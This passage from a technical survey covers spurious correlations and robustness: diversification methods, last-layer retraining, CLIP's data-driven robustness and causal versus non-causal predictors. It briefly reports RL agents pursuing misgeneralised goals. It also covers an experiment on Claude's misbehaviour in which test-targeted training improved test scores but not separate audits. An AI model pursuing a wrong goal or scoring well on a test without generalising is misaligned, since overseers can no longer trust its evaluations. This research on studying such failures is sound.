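The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero if knowing one prediction doesn't help you guess the other. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that no head predicts the same label for every input. Lee and colleagues aim for independent predictions rather than just different ones, because a rule and its exact opposite always disagree but use the same feature.

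DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted every training label, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained independently. On MNIST-CIFAR, where the intended feature was the photograph, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. On Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images whose test set comes from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used the unlabelled images.

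D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains its models one after another. The first is an ordinary model. The second must fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. For two labels, the penalty for agreement on an image is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to each label. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

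The table compares the better of D-BAT's two models with ordinary training. The first two datasets join a digit to a picture. The picture is the intended feature, but the digit predicts the label perfectly in training.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
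| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

### What the unlabelled data must contain

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, D-BAT's second model uses a different feature from the first. In training, colour and shape always agree with each other and with the label, and the first model predicts from colour. The unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training, in which colour and shape disagree. Under these assumptions, the best second model predicts from shape.

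The proof depends on those combinations. If the unlabelled photographs also showed cows only on grass and camels only on sand, the animal rule and the background rule would give the same answer for every image, and disagreement could not separate them. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabelled data is too easy to tell apart from the training data, the second model can give the usual answers on images that look like training data and the opposite answers on the rest, without learning a new feature. This may be part of why the vehicle result fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

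The best unlabelled data also depend on the method. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the spurious feature matched the true label in the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when the two matched half the time, and D-BAT when they never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these points.

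The two objectives explain the difference. If the spurious feature never matches the label, the right rule disagrees with the first model on every image, which D-BAT rewards. But either rule's answer then determines the other's, so DivDis penalises the pair as strongly as if they always agreed. If the spurious feature matches the label half the time, the two rules are independent, as DivDis requires. But D-BAT then pushes its second model to disagree with the first even on images where both rules are right.

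DivDis's success on Waterbirds may be partly because its unlabelled images came from the balanced validation set, in which bird and background are independent. CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way, and DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0% there, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

The network's own bias also still matters. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining could lower accuracy by 20 points. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could make one type of network generalise and another guess at random, or the reverse. Training more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement, so adding predictors does not guarantee that one of them will be right.

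Both methods also assume that the competing rules fit the training data about equally well. The two-story table does not quite meet this condition, because a head that uses only shape has a noticeably higher loss than the best predictor, which uses both features.

### How much a few labels add

If the diverse predictors include the right one, very few labels are needed to find it. Lee and colleagues usually asked for 16 labels, choosing the images on which the predictors differed most. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis with four such labels did better than two methods that retrained a network with 128.

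The two-story example shows why labels from the new distribution are so informative. Suppose one head follows shape and the other colour, and the spurious feature's match rate has fallen to 10%. One label from a test image on which the heads disagree is then enough to identify the right head at least 96% of the time, whereas unlimited training data would not favour either story.

This does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the new labels are information that the training data did not contain. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a head without new labels. A person can inspect which part of an image each head uses and keep the head that relies on the bird rather than the water. The information then comes from the person's knowledge of birds.

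### The agent that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for testing agents. In each level, the character starts at the left end and the coin is at the right end. The agent must avoid obstacles on the way and earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

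Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agents had learned to go right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

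The training levels varied widely in layout, but this did not help because the coin was always at the end of the level. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often. Waterbirds has proportionally more exceptions, yet ordinary training still does badly there, perhaps because a network can memorise a few dozen photographs more easily than a large supply of game levels.

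In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so it gave no basis for calling this choice wrong.

The most direct remedy is to train on levels that separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the region containing the reward was quite large.

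Other attempts use the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that continues to learn on levels with moved coins but receives no reward information there, much as DivDis and D-BAT use unlabelled images. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved its results, but when the agent decided whether to ask based on its internal state, it asked only after making mistakes. If an agent has learned to run right, its internal state may show no sign of a problem as it passes the coin.

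*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for informative training levels. It favours levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward the agent earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that runs past a reachable coin has high regret, so training concentrates on the levels that separate the two goals. Choosing levels by low reward alone is less reliable, because it can select levels on which even a perfect agent would earn little. The search still depends on which levels the designer makes possible. If the game can only place coins at the right-hand end, an agent that always runs right has zero regret on every level.

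## Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for assumptions?

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general collection of data before adapting it to a particular task. There are two reasons to hope that this makes models robust. First, a broad collection contains exceptions to many correlations that hold in a small dataset. A few thousand images may show every cow on grass, but hundreds of millions will include cows on beaches and in cartoons. Second, a pretrained network may already compute the features the task needs, so adapting it mostly means selecting them.

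Experiments partly support both hopes. But the data still have to contain the right exceptions to spurious correlations, and something has to determine which features the model uses.

### Why breaking a correlation adds information

Suppose someone adds new images to the two-story table, choosing their colours at random and using the original process to label them. In story A, the label follows shape, so a new image's colour matches its label only half the time. Once new images make up more than 29% of the data, colour's overall match rate falls below shape's 75%, and shape becomes the better predictor. In story B, the label follows the assigned colour, so colour still matches 85% of the time and remains the better predictor.

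The new images therefore make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the enlarged collection has a different distribution. A web collection isn't a randomised experiment, but it can have a similar effect if its many sources pair objects and backgrounds in different ways. Anyone who relies on such a collection assumes that it contains enough examples of the combinations that will matter later.

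### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, that networks often learn the right feature even when they make little use of it. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared against its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

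The network's score for an image was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Its problem was the relative weight of the two, which depends largely on the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proposed a method with two steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset with equally many examples from every group.

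The table gives worst-group accuracy. Unlike group DRO, last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The balanced dataset supplies the missing information, because a last layer that relied on the background would fit the data badly. But someone first had to recognise the background as the feature to balance, and then label it.

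Retraining the last layer also cannot restore a feature that the earlier layers never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on collages of a digit and another picture, using networks without pretraining. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained last layer could identify the other picture almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, retraining still worked for pictures of clothing but not for pictures of vehicles, which are much harder to learn than digits. A strong simplicity bias can therefore prevent a network from learning a feature at all.

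Retraining the last layer also brought limited gains when the researchers tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture. On images whose shape and texture belonged to different objects, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that on medical data the method could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

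Balancing a dataset protects only the groups that someone has defined. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always at least one group whose omission from a worst-group objective either gives no reason to depart from the ERM solution or allows a solution that is worse for that group than ERM. For example, suppose a model must predict a single number for three equally large groups whose ideal values are 0, 4 and 5. Minimising the average squared error, as ERM does, gives 3. Minimising the larger of the last two groups' errors gives 4.5, which raises the first group's error from 9 to 20.25.

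MARLA needs no group labels. It corrects an ERM model's outputs using only a few directions in the model's feature space, chosen mainly from examples where the model gave the true label a low probability. On a set of intensive-care records, this raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points from ERM's 72.1%. MARLA still assumes that a low probability on the true label indicates an example from a neglected group.

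### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The strongest evidence that large-scale pretraining removes the need for assumptions came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a duck" and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the dataset being classified. CLIP lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

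Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out why. A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too, so they measured "effective robustness", the accuracy beyond what one would expect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

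Here $\beta$ gives the typical accuracy on the shifted data of ImageNet-trained models that are as accurate on ImageNet as $f$.

Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on these captions did not have higher effective robustness than models trained on class labels for the same images, and both were far less robust than CLIP. A second experiment used about 15 million other Flickr images. One model learned its features from the images alone, then was trained on class labels obtained by a simple search for class names in the captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted data, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images accounted for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. *Caption supervision enables robust learners*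 (2022) is more favourable to captions and stresses how hard it is to separate their effect from those of dataset size, filtering and the loss function.

If the training images account for CLIP's advantage, the reason might be their variety or their resemblance to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation with a benchmark of sketches. They started with about 200 million training images and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with similar accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14%, so close resemblance to the test images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

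But this procedure left many other sketches in the training data. It might remove sketches of dogs that resembled a test image and keep sketches of cats. A later study with the same first author, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, ambiguous or "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They then compared CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

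| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Much of CLIP's success on drawings came from having seen drawings during training. The relative loss from excluding them was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is little reason to expect that more photographs alone would close the gap.

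Training on varied styles improves accuracy on a style absent from the training data, though less than training on examples of that style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training mostly on photographs and 30.1% after adding clip art, paintings and other styles but no sketches. A model also trained on sketches of the test classes reached 44.3%.

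The group also found that broader data can create a shortcut. They added sketches of some classes to the varied mixture and tested the model on sketches of other classes, with all the classes available as answers. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. They think the first model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen as sketches, which made style a spurious feature.

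### Spurious features in CLIP

CLIP also relies on backgrounds, even though nobody trained it on Waterbirds. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs and found about 42% accuracy for spiders on a beach, which is worse than guessing. The same paper argues that CLIP has learned both the stable features and the shortcuts, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found for smaller networks.

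Test images from the wild are harder to interpret than the pasted birds of Waterbirds, because photographs taken in unusual places may differ in more than their backgrounds. CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal on both usual backgrounds and unusual ones, such as grass for a polar bear. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a significant drop in CLIP's accuracy on the unusual backgrounds as evidence that CLIP uses the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gap.

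Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling ImageNet classes from misleading images. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models of this type, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on CelebA, which has one spurious feature, and UrbanCars, which has two. In UrbanCars, the model must tell city cars from country cars when the scene and a nearby object, such as a cow, may both point to the wrong answer. The table shows rank correlations. A value of 1 means that the two rankings of the models agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

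| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In 26 comparisons where only the model's size differed, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet but 4.2 points worse on the worst group of UrbanCars. The larger model did better on that group in almost half the comparisons and worse in the rest, so size seems irrelevant there rather than harmful. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Two models with 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

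The choice of training images seems to matter more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different models, so part of the gap may have other causes. Filtering also requires someone to judge which images are worth keeping, and that choice can favour some features over others.

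### Agents that search for the wrong reason

Language models have seen even more varied data, and they too can learn a new shortcut during further training. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

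In one training run, every factual question ended with an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, and no maths problem did. The instruction has no bearing on whether a search is necessary, but in training it correlated with searching as reliably as the subject of the question did, so the reward did not favour either clue. Two further runs used a tag that looked like an entry in a web index and a tag marked as a reference.

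The test compared the same maths problem with and without the cue:

$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem, cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem})$$

The problem is identical in both cases, so a large difference shows that the cue itself prompts the search. The table gives the percentage of searches on problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, which was new to the agent.

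| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Web-index tag | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Reference tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

Checking only the answers could miss this behaviour. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the tag. The answer-format cue reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

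The model's existing associations with a cue seem to have influenced which shortcuts it learned. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the factual questions, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Pretraining may therefore have made the shortcut easier to learn when the cue suggested searching.

In the reverse experiment, code-like cues on the maths problems caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The agent had improved at factual questions during training, from about 45% to 75%, but hardly at maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. If so, better agents could be more vulnerable to shortcuts. However, the evidence comes from one model with a single run per condition.

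Exceptions in the training data helped. When 80% of the examples with the answer-format cue called for a search, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but the effect disappeared at 70%. Each setting was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The researchers also changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one:

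$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

This reward reduced the effect of every cue to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy on the maths problems. The results cover only maths, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

The form of the training examples can also change what carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma.

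### Asking a model which features are spurious

The judge in the tool-use experiment supplied information about which problems need a search, which the original reward lacked. Other methods use language models in a similar way to find spurious features in image models.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in models like CLIP. One model writes a caption for every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the things the captions mention, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". The method then checks whether each of these is more or less common among the images that best match a query than in the whole collection. For the query "person", Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common in one model's top results than in the collection, and smiling people were 12.3 points more common. The researchers could check 15 such associations on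 a second set of faces, and 14 had the same direction.

The captions need not be accurate. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that do not, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The direction is therefore right whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. But a feature that the captioner never mentions has $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and goes undetected. Kirichenko and colleagues recall that earlier networks used metal tokens in chest X-rays to predict pneumonia, and a captioner could easily fail to mention these tokens.

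The formula also assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same in the top results as elsewhere. Suppose half of all men and half of all women in a collection are smiling, and the captioner detects 90% of women's smiles but only 50% of men's. If women make up half the collection and 80% of the top results, captions will mention smiling in 35% of the collection and 41% of the top results. The method would then indicate a preference for smiling people where none exists.

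A correct association is not necessarily spurious, so someone must still decide whether the feature should matter for the task. Several methods build in that decision from the start. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to rate 4,096 components of CLIP for how closely they relate to "background" or "location", and switches off those with high ratings. The researchers had named these features as spurious before the language model rated the components. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) corrects CLIP's scores without retraining it, but needs a small reference set balanced across the groups.

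One could instead let a language model choose the spurious features from a description of the task. This assumes that what people have written about such tasks holds for the dataset at hand. The assumption is reasonable for a well-known spurious feature, such as pasture in photos of cows, but weak for artefacts of a new scanner that nobody has described. A language model would presumably choose shape over colour as the feature that should determine a handwritten digit's label. This is right for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR, the version by Lin and colleagues in which colour is the cause.

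## Do robust predictors have to use causal features?

The standard advice for building a robust predictor is to predict the label from its causes, because the mechanism by which they produce the label should stay the same when other things change. But an agent can know how variables affect one another without predicting from causes alone. This reduces the apparent conflict between a 2024 theorem, which seems to make the advice a requirement, and a large experiment from the same year, which seems to refute it.

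### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask whether an agent needs a causal model to cope with new environments or whether other inductive biases are enough. Their agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the state of the environment. In the simple case of an image classifier, the decision is the predicted label and the utility is 1 if the label is correct. The agent's regret in an environment is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible there.

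The theorem covers shifts caused by interventions that change a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or reversing it. A shift can also be a mixture of such interventions, each applied with a given probability. The theorem applies to tasks where the decision does not affect the environment and no single policy is best in every environment.

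For almost all such tasks, an agent that decides optimally under every one of these shifts has revealed the causal graph, and the probabilities that go with it, for all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift, its decisions determine an approximate model $P'$ with

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \leq \gamma(\delta)$$

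for each variable $v_i$ and its direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$. The error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when the regret is zero, and grows in proportion to it while the regret is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the approximate model. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The two-story table can illustrate it. Suppose that an agent has to guess the label without seeing the image, and that an observer sees only its guesses. To find out whether colour affects the label, the observer takes three steps:

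1. Tell the agent that every image has been made red, the colour that stands for label 1. In story B, where colour causes the label, label 1 now has probability 0.85, so the agent guesses 1.
2. Tell the agent that this happens only with probability $q$, and that otherwise the label itself is set to 0. The probability of label 1 is now $0.85q$.
3. Lower $q$ until the agent starts to guess 0. This happens when $0.85q = 0.5$, at a $q$ of about 0.59.

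Dividing 0.5 by the value of $q$ at which the agent switches recovers the probability of 0.85. In story A, making an image red doesn't change the probability of its label, which stays at 50%. The agent therefore switches as soon as $q$ falls below 1, and dividing 0.5 by 1 gives 0.5.

In general, the switching point $q^*$ satisfies

$$q^* \Delta_1 = (1-q^*)\,\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_1$ is the advantage of the first decision under the first intervention, and $\Delta_2$ is the advantage of the second decision under the second. The observer knows the utility function and can calculate $\Delta_2$, so the switching point gives $\Delta_1$ and the unknown probability behind it. Repeating this with all variables but one held fixed recovers each mechanism in turn. The result is about information, so it does not imply that a network stores anything resembling a graph.

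### Why this does not rule out non-causal features

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. They chose this case because it is easier. An agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones by ignoring the extra information, so any knowledge needed for known shifts is also needed for unknown ones.

However, most predictors do not meet the theorem's condition. A fixed rule that receives neither a description of the shift nor any data from the new environment gives the same answer to the same input everywhere. No single policy is best in every environment, so training cannot remove all of a fixed rule's regret.

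A rule that uses only causal features can do worse than the best available rule. Suppose someone reverses every colour in the two-story data and tells the agent. In story A, colour then matches the label in 15% of cases, so the agent can predict the opposite of what colour indicates and be right 85% of the time. A rule that uses shape alone is right 75% of the time, so its regret is 10 points. In story B, the colours change before the process picks the labels, so colour still matches in 85% of cases and the agent should follow it as before. The agent needs a causal model to respond correctly to the reversal, but in story A the best response relies on a feature that is not a cause.

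Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. If the treatment suppresses fever, a normal temperature is weaker evidence of health than it was on the old ward. A doctor who knows this will still take temperatures, even though fever is an effect of the disease, but will interpret them differently.

The theorem also does not show how to obtain the causal model, and Richens and Everitt point out that data from a single distribution are not enough without further assumptions. Their condition is demanding, since it requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment. A predictor that will meet only a few kinds of shift needs less causal information. Some shifts, such as a change in how people select the examples, are not naturally described as interventions on variables in the environment.

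### An experiment on 16 tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the standard advice on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with named features, such as age or occupation, so they could use existing research to judge how each feature relates to the label. In each task, they used some environments for training and another for testing.

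They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included any that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may affect them in turn. "Anti-causal" features are those that the label almost certainly affects.

In the diabetes task, for example, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The sets differed greatly in size:

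| Task | Difference between environments | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose between them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models using all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and models using the causal features came last. The drop in accuracy from the training environments to the new one was no smaller for models using the causal features, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger than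 for models using all the features.

The size of the advantage varied by task. Accuracy in the new environment ranged from roughly 60% to 80% across the feature sets for income, but differed by only about one percentage point for diabetes. Most of the difference was between the small causal set and the other sets. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label. The drop in accuracy was indistinguishable between the arguably causal features and the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against restricting a model to a few undisputed causes, but weaker evidence that adding clearly non-causal features to a generous list of causes helps much.

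In all five tasks with anti-causal features, those features alone were no better than always predicting the more common label in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Methods designed to find stable or causal features did not help. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction applied to six tasks, and in four of them no set of features passed its test. For unemployment it identified two causes, but one was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect of being unemployed.

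### Could misclassified features explain the result?

The 16 lists of causes could be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check whether their conclusions depended on the lists. They removed features from the causal set one at a time, and added the remaining features to the arguably causal set one at a time. They also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these sets significantly outperformed the full set of features.

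The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Every feature set that beat the full set left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differed considerably between the training and test schools. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the only feature whose removal helped was among the least disputed causes in the experiment.

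These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature produced the result, but they do not show that the causal sets contained all the direct causes, as the theory requires. A census table, for example, contains few of the causes of a person's income.

### The causal predictor is best in the worst case

If the way a label depends on its direct causes never changes, a predictor that uses all of those causes has the smallest worst-case error under arbitrary interventions on the other variables. This guarantee is weaker than the standard advice to use causal features suggests, because another predictor may do much better on any particular shift.

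The linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues, with a noise variance of 10 in the label and 1 in its effect, shows how large a shift may have to be. Predicting from the cause alone gives an average squared error of 10 whatever happens to the effect. Predicting from both, with weights of 1/11 and 10/11, gives an error of 0.91 in training. If the variance of the effect's noise changes to $v$, the error becomes

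$$\frac{10 + 100\,v}{121}$$

which reaches 10 only when $v$ is 12. The effect has to become twelve times as noisy before the causal predictor is the better choice. Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in simulations, where using all features was best unless a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features.

They also suggest a simple reason why using all features might do well on real tables. If the environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one may be the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. The environments of Colored MNIST are also reweighted versions of one another, since each contains every combination of shape, colour and label. But their weights also depend on the label, and the best use of colour reverses.

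### Causal features that changed and others that did not

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the experiment did not test the theory. They examined income, voting and public health coverage, the three tasks with the largest gaps between models using causal features and models using all features. Many features on the causal lists were among those whose relation to the label changed most between environments. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty with vision in the coverage task. For many features outside the lists, the relation to the label hardly changed. A model with all the features could rely on these, so its advantage is unsurprising.

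Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the changing features either were not causes or were subject to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both a feature and the label. But the mechanism itself may also differ, as when employers in one region discriminate more than those in another. The changes they cite are also for one feature at a time, and a cause considered alone can have an unstable relationship with the label, as wet roads did across districts with different speed limits.

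In their reply, they explain why using all features worked better, but they also concede that, in practice, carefully listing the likely causes did not give experts a list of stable features.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation to show when causal features do win. They generated the outcome as

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

and called $x$ the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ the non-causal features. In training, $s$ was 1. When it stayed at 1 in the test, a regression on all the features did better, and when it became −1, a regression on $x$ alone did better.

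But $\mathbf{r}$ appears in the equation that generates $y$, so by the usual definition the features in $\mathbf{r}$ are also causes of $y$. Changing $s$ changes the mechanism that generates $y$, which the theory assumes is fixed. The result also depends on which term changes. Suppose that $x$, $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ and the noise are independent with variance 1, and that $a = 1$. When the sign of the $\mathbf{r}$ term flips, the average squared error is 2 for the regression on $x$ and 5 for the regression on both $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$. If the sign of the $x$ term flips instead, these errors are 6 and 5, and a regression on $\mathbf{r}$ alone has the lowest error, at 2. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable features. A test of causal features would need an $\mathbf{r}$ that is an effect of $y$ or shares a common cause with it.

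### When a hidden confounder shifts

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden confounders explain most of the puzzle. Let $U$ be a hidden confounder of the features $X$ and the label $Y$. The relation that a model can observe is an average over its values:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, u)\, P(u \mid X)$$

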